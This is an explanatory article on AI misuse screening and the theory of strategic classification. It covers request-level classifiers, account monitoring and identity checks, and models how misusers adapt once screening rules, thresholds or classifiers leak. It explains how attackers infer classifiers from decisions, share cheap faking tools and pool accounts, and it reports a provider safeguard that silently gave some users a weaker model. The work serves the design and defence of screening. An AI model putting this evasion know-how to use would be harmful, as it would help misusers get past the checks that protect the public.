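# Strategic classification and AI misuse screening: what happens when bad actors learn the rules

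## What AI misuse screening is and why its targets adapt

AI misuse screening is the set of checks that decide whether a request, an account or a customer may use an AI model or computing power. Companies that run large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), screen for uses that their policies forbid, including fraud, hacking and work on biological weapons. Cloud providers, which rent out the chips that models run on, can also screen their customers. As in spam filtering and credit scoring, the people being screened care about the result, and some change their behaviour once they learn what the screener looks for. Researchers call the study of this problem strategic classification.

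### Three layers of screening

Suppose someone pastes a program into a chat and asks the model to find its security flaws. The same request could come from a developer who plans to fix the program or from an intruder looking for a way in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses nearly the same example to explain why the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose.

A request-level classifier is a model that judges a single prompt, answer or exchange from that text alone, and its verdict determines whether the answer is sent. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) says that Anthropic's classifiers are themselves Claude models. Each checks for a particular kind of violation, and several can run during a conversation. When one flags a violation, the system can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Providers must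 screen trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so cost limits what they can check. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the deployed model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at every token, instead of running a second language model over the text. With an extra processor for the classifier, output fell by only 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users.

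Account-level monitoring assesses the behaviour of an account, or a group of linked accounts, over time to decide whether to warn, suspend or ban. In the example, it might show that the same account had submitted programs from a dozen unrelated companies within a fortnight. *Magnet* (2026) argues for this layer because a user can build up a harmful capability through small, harmless-looking tasks in separate conversations, so that no single conversation contains the goal. It proposes tracking what a user has got the system to produce so far rather than guessing at their intent.

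That kind of tracking needs stored records. Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it began keeping data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model for this reason. Many businesses in regulated industries found the policy hard to accept. Anthropic then designed a version in which the customer's own cloud account can hold the records, and it offered eligible customers zero retention until that version was ready. By the company's own reasoning, zero retention makes it harder to detect misuse that spans many sessions.

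The remaining layer is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who a customer is and sometimes who stands behind them. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals provide a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and organisations must also provide a legal name, an address and a business registration number. The result helps determine whether the person or firm gets an account, or a capability that others do not. For the request above, such a check could establish that the asker works for a registered security firm, but not that the program belongs to one of the firm's clients. A cloud provider that rents out chips without running the model usually sees much less of the content, so it relies more on identity checks.

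In practice, providers combine the layers. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users already flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Access to the company's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity work requires verified identity, legal attestations and monitoring, The Next Web reports. Combining the layers helps when credentials are stolen, because the account belongs to a verified customer and only a change in its behaviour can reveal the thief.

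### Scores, thresholds and errors

In each of these checks, the screener measures features, which are observable properties such as a word in a prompt, the number of requests in an hour or the age of an account. It combines them into a score, a single number that rises as misuse looks more likely, and acts when the score reaches a threshold.

The email filter SpamBayes, a case study in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), has all three in simple form. It scores each word by how often the word has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the word scores into a score for the message. It labels messages that score between its two thresholds "unsure". An AI provider can treat its own uncertain cases similarly by passing them to a human reviewer.

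A false positive is an honest user the screener flags, and a false negative is a misuser it lets through. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more misusers but also flags more honest users, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of benign activity in a validation set. At that setting, their classifier detected 93.1% of harmful test segments, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. Both figures come from recorded activity, so they don't measure how well the classifier would work once misusers adapted to it.

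A screening test can seem very accurate and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because misusers are rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to misusers, a test that detects 99% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users will flag 99 misusers and 9,999 honest users.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misusers | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Honest users | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
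| All accounts | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 flags, 99 (about 1%) are correct. A provider that banned users on this signal alone would remove about a hundred honest customers for every misuser. The provider would have to cut the false positive rate to about one in 10,000 honest users for half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If it has the same error rates and runs only on the flagged accounts, about 98 misusers and 100 honest users remain flagged, so roughly half the flags are correct. But an honest security researcher who sets off a request-level classifier is likely to set off account-level monitoring too, for the same reason, and a misuser who has prepared for one check may have prepared for both.

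Real enforcement runs at a larger scale than the example. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, along with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Reversals came to about 3% of appeals and 0.1% of bans. Neither percentage is a false positive rate, because most holders of banned accounts did not appeal and the totals don't show how many of them were honest. The number of bans is also not a count of dangerous users, since it includes bans for breaching the terms of service and the company's rules on supported regions.

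### Why misusers differ from random error

The table assumes that a fixed 1% of misusers get through by chance, which is fair when nobody reacts to the test. But misusers can see whether an attempt worked and try again if it failed. Suppose each attempt has a separate 1% chance of success. A hundred misusers who make ten attempts each will then have about ten successes between them, rather than the one in the table. A single misuser has an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts. These figures assume that nobody learns from failure. If misusers do learn, their later attempts should do better, unless the consequences of each failure, such as losing an account or needing a new identity document, make them give up first.

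Bad actors also learn from each other. This can happen openly. In consumer credit, for example, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) found more than 50,000 websites with the phrase "hack your credit score". The exchange is harder to measure for AI models, though Anthropic's investigators watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums for it. The company's latest threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes persistent actors who continuously test its safeguards, and an espionage group that used AI to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security software detected it. Outside software detected the malware, not Anthropic's own screening, but the cycle of detection and revision is the same.

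In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) distinguished this problem from ordinary change in data. Engineers already had methods for "concept drift", in which the patterns a model learned become outdated. Those methods assume that the data changes independently of the classifier, but spammers switched to new tricks each time engineers updated their filters to catch the current ones.

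The general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, so an admissions office might want to use it to score applicants. But books are cheap, and parents who heard of the rule could buy books nobody reads, so the number would stop being a good predictor.

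Some features are harder to fake than a bookshelf. Hardt and colleagues point out that if a spammer sends a message to deliver a harmful link, removing the link defeats the purpose of the message. Manipulation cost is what a person must spend or give up to change a feature without changing what they really are or intend. A feature with a high manipulation cost can stay informative even when everyone knows about it.

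Honest users adapt as well. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that only malicious senders alter their messages, while Hardt and colleagues assumed that anyone might. The second assumption seems closer to AI use, where a legitimate security researcher who meets a refusal will naturally rephrase the request, so rewording is weak evidence of bad intent.

### What can leak

A leak occurs when misusers learn some or all of the screening logic through disclosure, theft, shared experience or inference from results. Some leaked details are more useful to them than others.

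A misuser who knows which features a classifier measures can focus on changing those. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary gains nothing by altering any other property, so the list of features alone saves wasted work. Some of that list has to be public, because customers need to know which documents an identity check accepts.

People who know the threshold know how much they need to change. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, give the example of universities that publish past admission cutoffs. Applicants don't know this year's cutoff, so they aim for last year's. An old threshold is useful as long as the new one stays close to it.

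A leak of the model itself is worse than either, because anyone with a copy can test against it privately, without limit and without risking an account. It is also harder to repair, because a provider can move a threshold quickly but may have to train a new classifier to replace a compromised one.

A misuser who is refused instantly can tell which request caused the refusal. A ban that arrives a week later is much harder to trace to any one act, but it gives the misuser another week to work, and anyone who knows the usual delay can plan around it. Anthropic's threat report describes an attacker who used a stolen API key (the credential that gives software access to a model) for roughly three weeks to target further victims.

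The remaining signal is the outcome of each attempt, which a provider can blur but hardly hide, because the user either gets useful help or does not. Anthropic tried blurring it in June 2026. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company released Fable 5 with a safeguard that silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Users found this in the release's 319-page safety document, and researchers objected. Within days Anthropic promised to make each switch visible and give software developers a reason for it, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The silence had kept a signal from misusers, but it had also given honest researchers worse answers without their knowledge.

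An attacker who sees only a classifier's decisions can sometimes learn enough to get past it. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek rejected the assumption that the attacker starts with perfect knowledge of the classifier. They found efficient ways to learn how to evade linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and showed that these methods work on real spam data. The classifiers that AI companies now use are far more complicated, so the result does not carry over directly, but it weakens the case for any plan that relies on keeping the formula secret.

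### From spam filters to strategic classification

The formal study of the problem grew out of spam filtering. Dalvi and colleagues described it as a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters a message only when they lose less by changing it than they gain from its delivery. Computing a stable equilibrium of the whole game was infeasible, so they had the players take turns. The filter is first trained as if no one were altering messages, the spammer then makes the change that gets through with the least loss, and the filter adjusts to that change. In their experiments, a filter that anticipated the spammer could greatly outperform a standard one, but they assumed that both players knew everything about each other, which they concede is unlikely in practice.

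In 2011 Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer recast the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. Hardt and colleagues kept that order and named the field "strategic classification". They objected to earlier work that treated the two sides' interests as wholly opposed, since a good student and a good college both gain from an admission. An honest user and an AI provider also share interests. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their assumptions about how hard gaming would be were quite inaccurate.

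Hardt and colleagues looked for classifiers that stay accurate when their rules are public, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. They allowed that some tasks may turn out to need secrecy. The usual alternative, which Björkegren and colleagues call the "industry approach," is to keep the rule secret and retrain from time to time, but the cycle of adaptation and retraining isn't guaranteed to settle down. Anthropic's public account of its safeguards falls between the two, describing the methods but not the thresholds. How well this compromise works depends on how fast misusers adapt and how much accuracy a screen loses when its logic leaks.

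## Theory: how a rational misuser responds to a known rule

The hardest misuser to screen out is one who knows the whole rule and responds to it without error. Hardt and colleagues built their model of strategic classification around such a person. Real misusers know less and make more mistakes, but a provider can use the model to plan for the worst case and to see which facts about misusers matter most.

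### The game, step by step

The screener moves first and publishes a rule, f, which accepts or refuses every possible set of features. A user with true features x then studies the rule and chooses which features, u, to present. Presenting u instead of x costs c(x, u), and presenting the truth costs nothing. The user's best response is the choice that leaves them best off after costs:

choose the u that maximises f(u) − c(x, u)

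Hardt and colleagues set f(u) to 1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal, so turning a refusal into an acceptance is worth 2. A user the rule already accepts has no reason to change anything. A user the rule refuses finds the accepted set of features with the lowest switching cost, and switches only if that cost is below 2. If the cost is exactly 2, the user gains nothing by switching and keeps their original features.

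The screener bases its decision on the features a user presents, but wants that decision to match what the user really is, which depends on the true features. The best rule is therefore the one that makes the fewest errors after users have changed what they present in response to it. This rule can differ greatly from the one that makes the fewest errors on data from people who had no reason to pretend.

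### A worked example

Suppose a provider gives every applicant a legitimacy score from 0 to 10. Misusers have true scores below 5 and honest users have true scores of 5 or more. If nobody faked anything, a threshold of 5 would separate them perfectly.

Suppose access is worth $300 to a misuser and each faked point costs $100. A misuser will pay for just under three points, so at a threshold of 5, every misuser with a true score above 2 gets in. To keep out all misusers with true scores below 5, the provider has to raise the threshold to 8. A misuser with a true score of 4.9 would then need 3.1 points, which cost $310, more than access is worth. At a threshold of 7.8, the same misuser would pay $290 and gain $10.

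The lowest safe threshold is 5 plus the number of points that $300 buys, so it depends heavily on the price of a point. If someone builds and shares a tool that fakes points for $50 each, misusers can raise their scores by almost six points. The provider would then need a threshold of 11, which is above the scale's maximum of 10.

| Cost of one faked point | Points that $300 buys | Lowest threshold that keeps out every misuser |
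|---:|---:|---|
| $100 | 3 | 8 |
| $75 | 4 | 9 |
| $60 | 5 | 10 |
| $50 | 6 | None on the scale |
| $30 | 10 | None on the scale |

If raising a score costs $50 a point, the strictest possible rule still admits misusers with true scores above 4. Below $30 a point, a misuser who starts from zero can afford a perfect score, and the provider can no longer learn anything from the score.

After a leak, the provider can therefore shift the rule and keep using the score if misusers have learned the features and the threshold but still find the score hard to fake. If they have also learned an easy way to fake it, shifting the rule only delays the problem, and the provider needs a feature that is harder to fake.

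The example also shows why the screener has to commit to the rule, as the leader does in any Stackelberg game. With the threshold at 8, misusers give up and present their true scores, while honest users present 8 or more. A provider looking at this data would see nobody between 5 and 8 and might decide that a threshold of 6 would work just as well. It would work on the data already collected, but misusers with true scores above 3 would start faking again. Retraining on the latest data can undo the protection in this way.

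### Which features deserve weight

Most screens combine several features, and some are harder to change than others. For the simplest case, Hardt and colleagues assume that each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit to raise and none to lower. They show that the screener then loses nothing by weighting each feature in proportion to its effort per unit. If two sets of feature values take the same effort to reach, anyone who can reach one can reach the other, so a rule that accepts only one of them keeps nobody out. Their algorithm then finds the right threshold by trying candidates on examples whose true class is known.

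Under this result, how hard a feature is to fake matters more than how well it predicts misuse. A feature that predicts misuse very well in data where no one is gaming the rule gets no weight if anyone can fake it without effort.

The result holds for costs that they call separable, where the cost of a move is an amount that depends on the features presented minus an amount that depends on the user's starting point. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar conjecture, no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal rule. These are worst-case results, and a provider with a handful of features could still find a good rule by trial.

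### Manipulation graphs

Measuring the effort needed per point works for a score but not for a document that a user either can or can't produce. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) uses a manipulation graph for such cases. Each node is a complete set of features, and an arrow from one node to another means that a user who really has the first set can present the second. Users move only when the rule refuses their true node and accepts a node one arrow away. The screener tries to accept only nodes that have no arrow leading to them from a misuser's node.

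In the example, an arrow runs from each score to every score less than three points higher. The shared tool adds arrows to scores up to six points higher. This graph shows that a leak can open a route without changing the rule, and that a provider can close a route without knowing exactly how hard it is to use. Arrows can also run only one way, since an account can get older but not newer.

Cohen and colleagues ask how much harder it is to learn a good rule when people respond to it. They found that any family of rules a screener can learn in the ordinary setting remains learnable, provided that each user has at most a fixed number of options, k. The worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to the logarithm of k if the screener knows the graph and sees each user's true features before choosing a rule, but in proportion to k itself if the screener sees only what users choose to present.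 With 1,000 options per user, and ignoring constants, those factors are about 10 and 1,000.

An AI provider is usually in the worse position, because it sees an account only as its owner presents it. Cohen and colleagues point to one way around this during training. When a rule accepts everyone or refuses everyone, nobody has a reason to fake anything, so people present their true features. Collecting such data would be very damaging for a provider with live customers, since it would have to let every misuser in or turn every customer away in the meantime.

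### The burden on honest users

In the example, a threshold of 8 produces no errors only because honest users fake their scores too. An honest user with a true score of 6 needs two more points, which cost $200, and will pay for them if access is worth $300 to them as well.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as the minimum that each person who deserves acceptance would have to spend to get it, averaged over all such people. To see how it grows, suppose that 10 misusers have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 5, 1,000 honest users have true scores spread evenly from 5 to 10, and each faked point costs $100.

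| Threshold | Misusers admitted | Honest users below the threshold | Average burden per honest user |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 6 | 0 | $0 |
| 6 | 4 | 200 | $10 |
| 7 | 2 | 400 | $40 |
| 8 | 0 | 600 | $90 |

The burden rises faster than the threshold, because each increase affects more honest users and also demands more effort from those already affected. Milli and colleagues proved that the trade-off is general. They assume that looking more trustworthy takes more effort the further a person has to climb, and that looking less trustworthy takes none. Under those conditions, any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the ordinary rule also imposes a higher social burden. They argue that institutions should often choose a threshold between the ordinary one and the most accurate one.

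Honest users may not fake their scores as this model assumes. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) object in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* that a spam filter designed on this model may reach its best accuracy only if legitimate senders also disguise their mail. If only bad actors respond, as in their own model and that of Dalvi and colleagues, the threshold of 8 would refuse 600 of the 1,000 honest users. AI users probably fall between these two assumptions, since many honest people will give up when refused.

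If honest users don't change their behavior in response to the rule, the choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Hardt and colleagues count all errors equally. A provider that did the same would leave the threshold at 5 and admit the six misusers, because each extra point in the table stops two more misusers but refuses 200 more honest users. Raising the threshold makes sense only if admitting one misuser does more than 100 times as much harm as refusing one honest user. That could easily be true of help with a biological weapon but is unlikely to be true of spam, which is a reason to set different thresholds for different capabilities.

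The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the loan threshold in their calculations widened the gap in burden between the two groups. They also proved that a gap appears between groups with identical scores if one group pays more to change them. In the example, honest users who pay $200 a point instead of $100 face an average burden of $180 at a threshold of 8. Those with true scores below 6.5 would go without access, because reaching the threshold would cost them more than the $300 that access is worth. An independent researcher with no employer to vouch for them could be in this position.

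### Where AI misuse breaks the assumptions

The model gives each person one set of features and one decision, but a misuser can open many accounts. At a threshold of 8, this doesn't help a misuser whose accounts all have true scores below 5, because raising any of them to 8 still isn't profitable. If the provider compromises on a threshold of 7, extra accounts help a lot, because any account with a true score above 4 gets in. If a misuser's accounts had independent true scores spread evenly from 0 to 5, one account would have a 20% chance of getting in, and the chance that at least one of ten got in would be 89%. Accounts run by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

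Sharing an account changes the sums more. If five misusers share one accepted account and each gets $300 of value from it, the account is worth $1,500. That is enough to buy 15 points at $100 each, which would clear any threshold on the scale. A reseller network, which sells access through many accounts and often hides the real users, can spread its costs in the same way. Limits on how much any one account can do help the provider because they reduce what an accepted account is worth.

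Misusers also affect each other's payoffs. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, add a term to each person's payoff for the harm that other people's manipulation does to them. If every parent buys books to impress a school, the price of books goes up. If half the students in a class claim to rank first, the university may start checking. They proved that when this harm is mutual and grows in a regular way, people settle into a single predictable pattern of manipulation, and the screener can learn a rule that takes this pattern into account. Hundreds of accounts that copy one trick could harm each other in a similar way by becoming conspicuous.

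But misusers who teach each other have the opposite effect, because they make manipulation cheaper. Suppose the shared tool in the example costs $10,000 to build. A misuser with a true score of 4 needs four more points to reach a threshold of 8. At $100 a point that costs $400, so they don't try. With the tool it costs $200, which leaves a gain of $100. The tool is therefore worth building only if more than 100 such misusers split its cost, and then all of them can reach the threshold. Small changes in how well misusers cooperate could therefore cause a large jump in evasion, and Hossain and colleagues' result doesn't cover this case.

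Milli and colleagues give the example of self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to teach each other how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Since a screener can hardly predict how such knowledge will spread, the researchers suggest planning for a fully informed opponent but raising the threshold gradually to the strict level this requires. An AI provider that did this would spare honest users the strict threshold for a time, but it might move too slowly if misusers shared what they know faster than expected.

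A blocked misuser can also go to another provider, which the model leaves out. Suppose a rival offers the misuser help worth $250 without any checks. Getting past this provider's screen is then worth only $50 more, enough to pay for half a point, so a threshold of 5.5 keeps every misuser out. The provider's records would show that the screen had stopped them all, though the misusers had lost almost nothing. A provider can't detect this displacement from its own data. Honest users can leave too. With the same alternative available, half of the honest users in the example, those with true scores below 7.5, would leave rather than pay to reach a threshold of 8.

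### Learning when costs are unknown

All the calculations so far assume that the provider knows what faking costs. This assumption matters because, in the table of prices, an error of $25 in the cost of a point moves the safe threshold from 8 to 9. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption. Its screener assesses people one at a time and updates the rule after each, and its algorithms guarantee a finite number of both mistakes and manipulations. The guarantee requires, among other conditions, that the screener and the users both know the form and size of the cost. The paper gives examples in which the guarantee fails when one of the conditions is dropped.

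Dong and colleagues study a setting where each person has a different cost of manipulation, and the screener sees neither that cost nor the manipulator's original features. They measure success by Stackelberg regret, which is the screener's total loss minus the loss it would have had under the best single rule in hindsight, given how people would have responded to that rule. For a broad family of costs, their algorithm brings the average regret towards zero. Honest users speed up the learning because they don't change their features, which gives the screener more information about how to adjust the rule.

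Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, found that the order in which the screener learns things can greatly affect how many mistakes it makes. They assume that one of a known list of rules is perfect, and that each person can change their features up to a personal limit that the screener doesn't know. If the screener sees a person's true features before picking a rule, it can rank the remaining rules by how far that person would have to move to satisfy each, and use the one in the middle. If a misuser gets in, the perfect rule must be harder for that person to satisfy, so the screener discards the rule it used and all those that are as easy or easier. If the rule refuses an honest user, the screener discards that rule and all those that are as hard or harder. Each mistake removes about half the list, so with 1,000 candidate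 rules the screener makes at most about 10 mistakes.

If the screener has to pick the rule before seeing the true features, a mistake may eliminate only one candidate rule. In the worst case the screener then makes 999 mistakes, although forcing that many on a screener who chooses rules at random takes a very long sequence of users.

All these methods also require feedback after each decision on whether the person was honest. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, but an AI provider may never learn that an accepted account belonged to a misuser, and it learns even less about the people it refused. This lack of feedback seems more serious than the unknown costs, because an algorithm can't correct undetected mistakes.

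### The risk of getting caught

In the models so far, the screener's only tool is the rule. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds checks on whether the features are genuine. The expected cost of faking a feature is then the cost of the fake itself plus the chance of detection multiplied by what the person loses if the screener catches them. That loss includes the access they hoped for and any penalty.

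In the example, this can make the threshold of 8 effective again after the shared tool had defeated it, even though points are still cheap to fake. At $50 a point, a misuser with a true score just under 5 pays about $150 to reach 8 and gets $300 of access, a net gain of about $150. Suppose the provider detects a quarter of all fakes, and a detected misuser loses both the access and a $300 deposit. The expected loss is a quarter of $600, or $150, which cancels the gain.

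A misuser who can easily start again is much harder to deter. If the only penalty beyond lost access is the $20 cost of another account, the provider would have to detect 47% of fakes to get the same effect. Even that assumes the provider detects the fake before the misuser has benefited, since a ban after three weeks of use takes away much less than $300.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that whether people can game a feature depends on the verification policy as much as on the feature. In their main example, an applicant can fake a report of their assets or earn a genuine credential. The applicant fakes the report when the chance of detection is 5%, but earns the credential when it is 40%. An honest AI user who falls short of a threshold might respond similarly by completing a real verification, but a misuser often has no honest way to qualify.

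Checks sometimes accuse honest people, so more checking isn't always better. In their model, total welfare is highest when checks are just strong enough to deter faking. They also found that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers to reach that level with rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks and mild penalties.

### How closely people follow the model

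If everyone in the example played a perfect best response, nobody would present a score between 5 and 8, and many would present exactly 8. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) looked for such jumps in earlier studies of real scores and mostly didn't find them. US lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as the cutoff for their best rates, yet the scores in a 2003 dataset show no jump there. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to buy just enough fake reviews to cross a rounding point, but the ratings show no significant jump at those points either.

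Researchers did find a jump in scores just above the pass mark on New York's high school exit exams. Before reforms in 2012, teachers who graded the exams lifted some students' scores to just above that mark. The jump vanished once the reforms had largely removed their chance to do this. Unlike borrowers and restaurant owners, the teachers knew the rule exactly and controlled the score directly. A misuser with a leaked threshold and a reliable tool would be in much the same position, so the standard model may describe the time after a serious leak better than ordinary use.

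For ordinary use, Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The best threshold in this model is less strict, which reduces the burden on honest users. Hardt and colleagues reached a similar practical result in their spam tests, where classifiers midway between their own and a standard one often gave an excellent balance of accuracy and resistance to gaming.

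*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) shows that clumsy gaming can hurt the screener as well as help it. People who misjudge the weight of each feature may stop short of the threshold or go well past it. If those who stop short are mostly qualified and those who overshoot are mostly unqualified, the screener would do better against perfectly rational people. In the paper's user study, participants tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one, and the bias grew when the rule had more features or less even weights.

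People can now ask a language model for advice instead of working out a response themselves. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested how good that advice is. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each person should divide their effort among features such as education, income and debt. They didn't give the models the decision rule. They then compared how much the advice raised each person's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with how much a theoretical best response would raise it.

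| Setting | Theoretical response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

In most settings the average gains came fairly close to what the theory predicts, and in a few cases they exceeded it. This was possible because the language models sometimes recommended more effort than the reward was worth. Their advice also varied more from person to person than the theoretical response did, and it spread the effort more evenly. In hiring, the theoretical response put nearly all the effort into computer skills, while GPT-5 also put a good deal into education.

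The study had no human participants, and it simulated applicants for jobs and loans, whom a language model has no reason to refuse. The newest model tested dates from August 2025, so current ones might do better. Still, the failure on loans is informative. The theoretical response put most of the effort into changing the number of real estate loans, but none of the language models put much there. Without the rule, the models did well when the score depended on features that anyone would expect to matter and badly when it depended on one that few people would guess.

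## Theory: who adapts faster, the screener or the misuser

In a best-response analysis, the provider publishes a rule and misusers respond to it once. In practice, the provider keeps retraining its detector on new data and redeploying it, while misusers keep changing what they do. Performative prediction is the study of this loop, in which deploying a model changes the data it will later face. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) date the field to a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues and describe strategic classification as probably its most studied case.

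The theory starts from a distribution map, written D(θ). Here θ stands for the detector's settings, such as a threshold or the weight on each feature, and D(θ) is the mix of behaviour the provider will see once people have reacted to those settings. The performative risk is the detector's average error on that mix:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The loss, ℓ, is the penalty for the detector's error on one case. The settings θ appear twice because changing them alters both the detector's verdicts and the behaviour it screens. A test on last month's data holds that behaviour fixed, so it measures only the change in verdicts.

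### When retraining settles

The simplest way to cope is to retrain on whatever data the current detector produces, deploy the result and repeat. Suppose the detector has a single setting, a threshold, and each retraining follows this rule:

new θ = 2 + ε × old θ

The 2 is what the threshold would be if misusers ignored it, and ε measures how strongly they react to it. When the provider raises the threshold by one point, the misusers' reaction raises the next threshold by ε points.

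| Retraining | Threshold if ε = 0.5 | Threshold if ε = 1.2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 7.28 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 10.74 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 14.88 |

When ε is 0.5, each step is half the size of the last, and the threshold approaches 4, where retraining no longer changes it. When ε is 1.2, each step is 20% larger than the last, so the threshold never settles. In a real system, the threshold would soon reach the top of its scale, and the screener would refuse nearly everybody.

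Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, restate and extend. Repeated retraining converges if

ε < μ / β

In this formula, ε is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the settings, μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β measures how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the resting point by at most εβ/μ. For squared error, β and μ are equal, so the condition in the example is that ε is below 1. Retraining therefore settles if people react weakly enough to each change in the detector.

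For a misuse detector, ε depends mainly on how much effort manipulation takes and how easily tricks spread. It is small if the features are hard to fake and large if a reseller network can copy one successful change to hundreds of accounts. It also depends on whose behaviour the provider trains on. Misusers are so rare that the data from all accounts may barely change even if every misuser reacts strongly. But providers often need training sets with a much higher share of misuse than ordinary traffic, and if half the cases in a set are misuse, half come from people who may be trying to evade the detector.

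The reaction can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose θ is the weight on a telltale phrase. Misusers drop the phrase once it counts against them. It then no longer predicts much, so retraining lowers its weight, and misusers can safely use it again. With ε at −0.5, the weight goes 0, 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 and settles near 1.33. With ε at −1.2, it goes 0, 2, −0.4, 2.48, and the swings keep growing.

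### A stable detector and the best detector

A stable point is a detector that retraining leaves unchanged, like the threshold of 4. An optimal point is the detector with the lowest performative risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in general neither implies the other. A provider can confirm that a detector is stable by retraining it once, but to confirm that it is optimal, the provider would have to know how people would react to every alternative.

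*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg et al., 2026) gives a loan example with simple formulas for the stable and optimal points. The bank's prediction partly comes true, because applicants it favours become more likely to repay and the others less likely. If b is the strength of the link between an applicant's feature and repayment before the bank intervenes, and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect on repayment, the stable setting is b/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is b/(1 − 2ε). With b and ε both at 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. Their average squared errors are 0.188 and 0.183, so a bank that simply retrained would lose very little accuracy.

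A misuse screen can do much worse. Take the previous section's ten misusers, with true scores below 5, and its 1,000 honest users, with scores of 5 or more. Suppose now that honest users never fake, and that the provider moves the threshold in tenths of a point and considers one admitted misuser as bad as 10,000 refused honest users.

The provider starts with a threshold of 5, and six misusers fake a score of exactly 5. On that data the best threshold is 5.1, which would have stopped all six and refused only 20 honest users. The misusers who can still reach 5.1 then fake that score instead. The threshold keeps rising for 30 retrainings until it reaches 8, where faking is no longer worth the effort. A threshold of 5 then looks perfect on the latest data, so the next retraining resets it to 5 and the cycle repeats.

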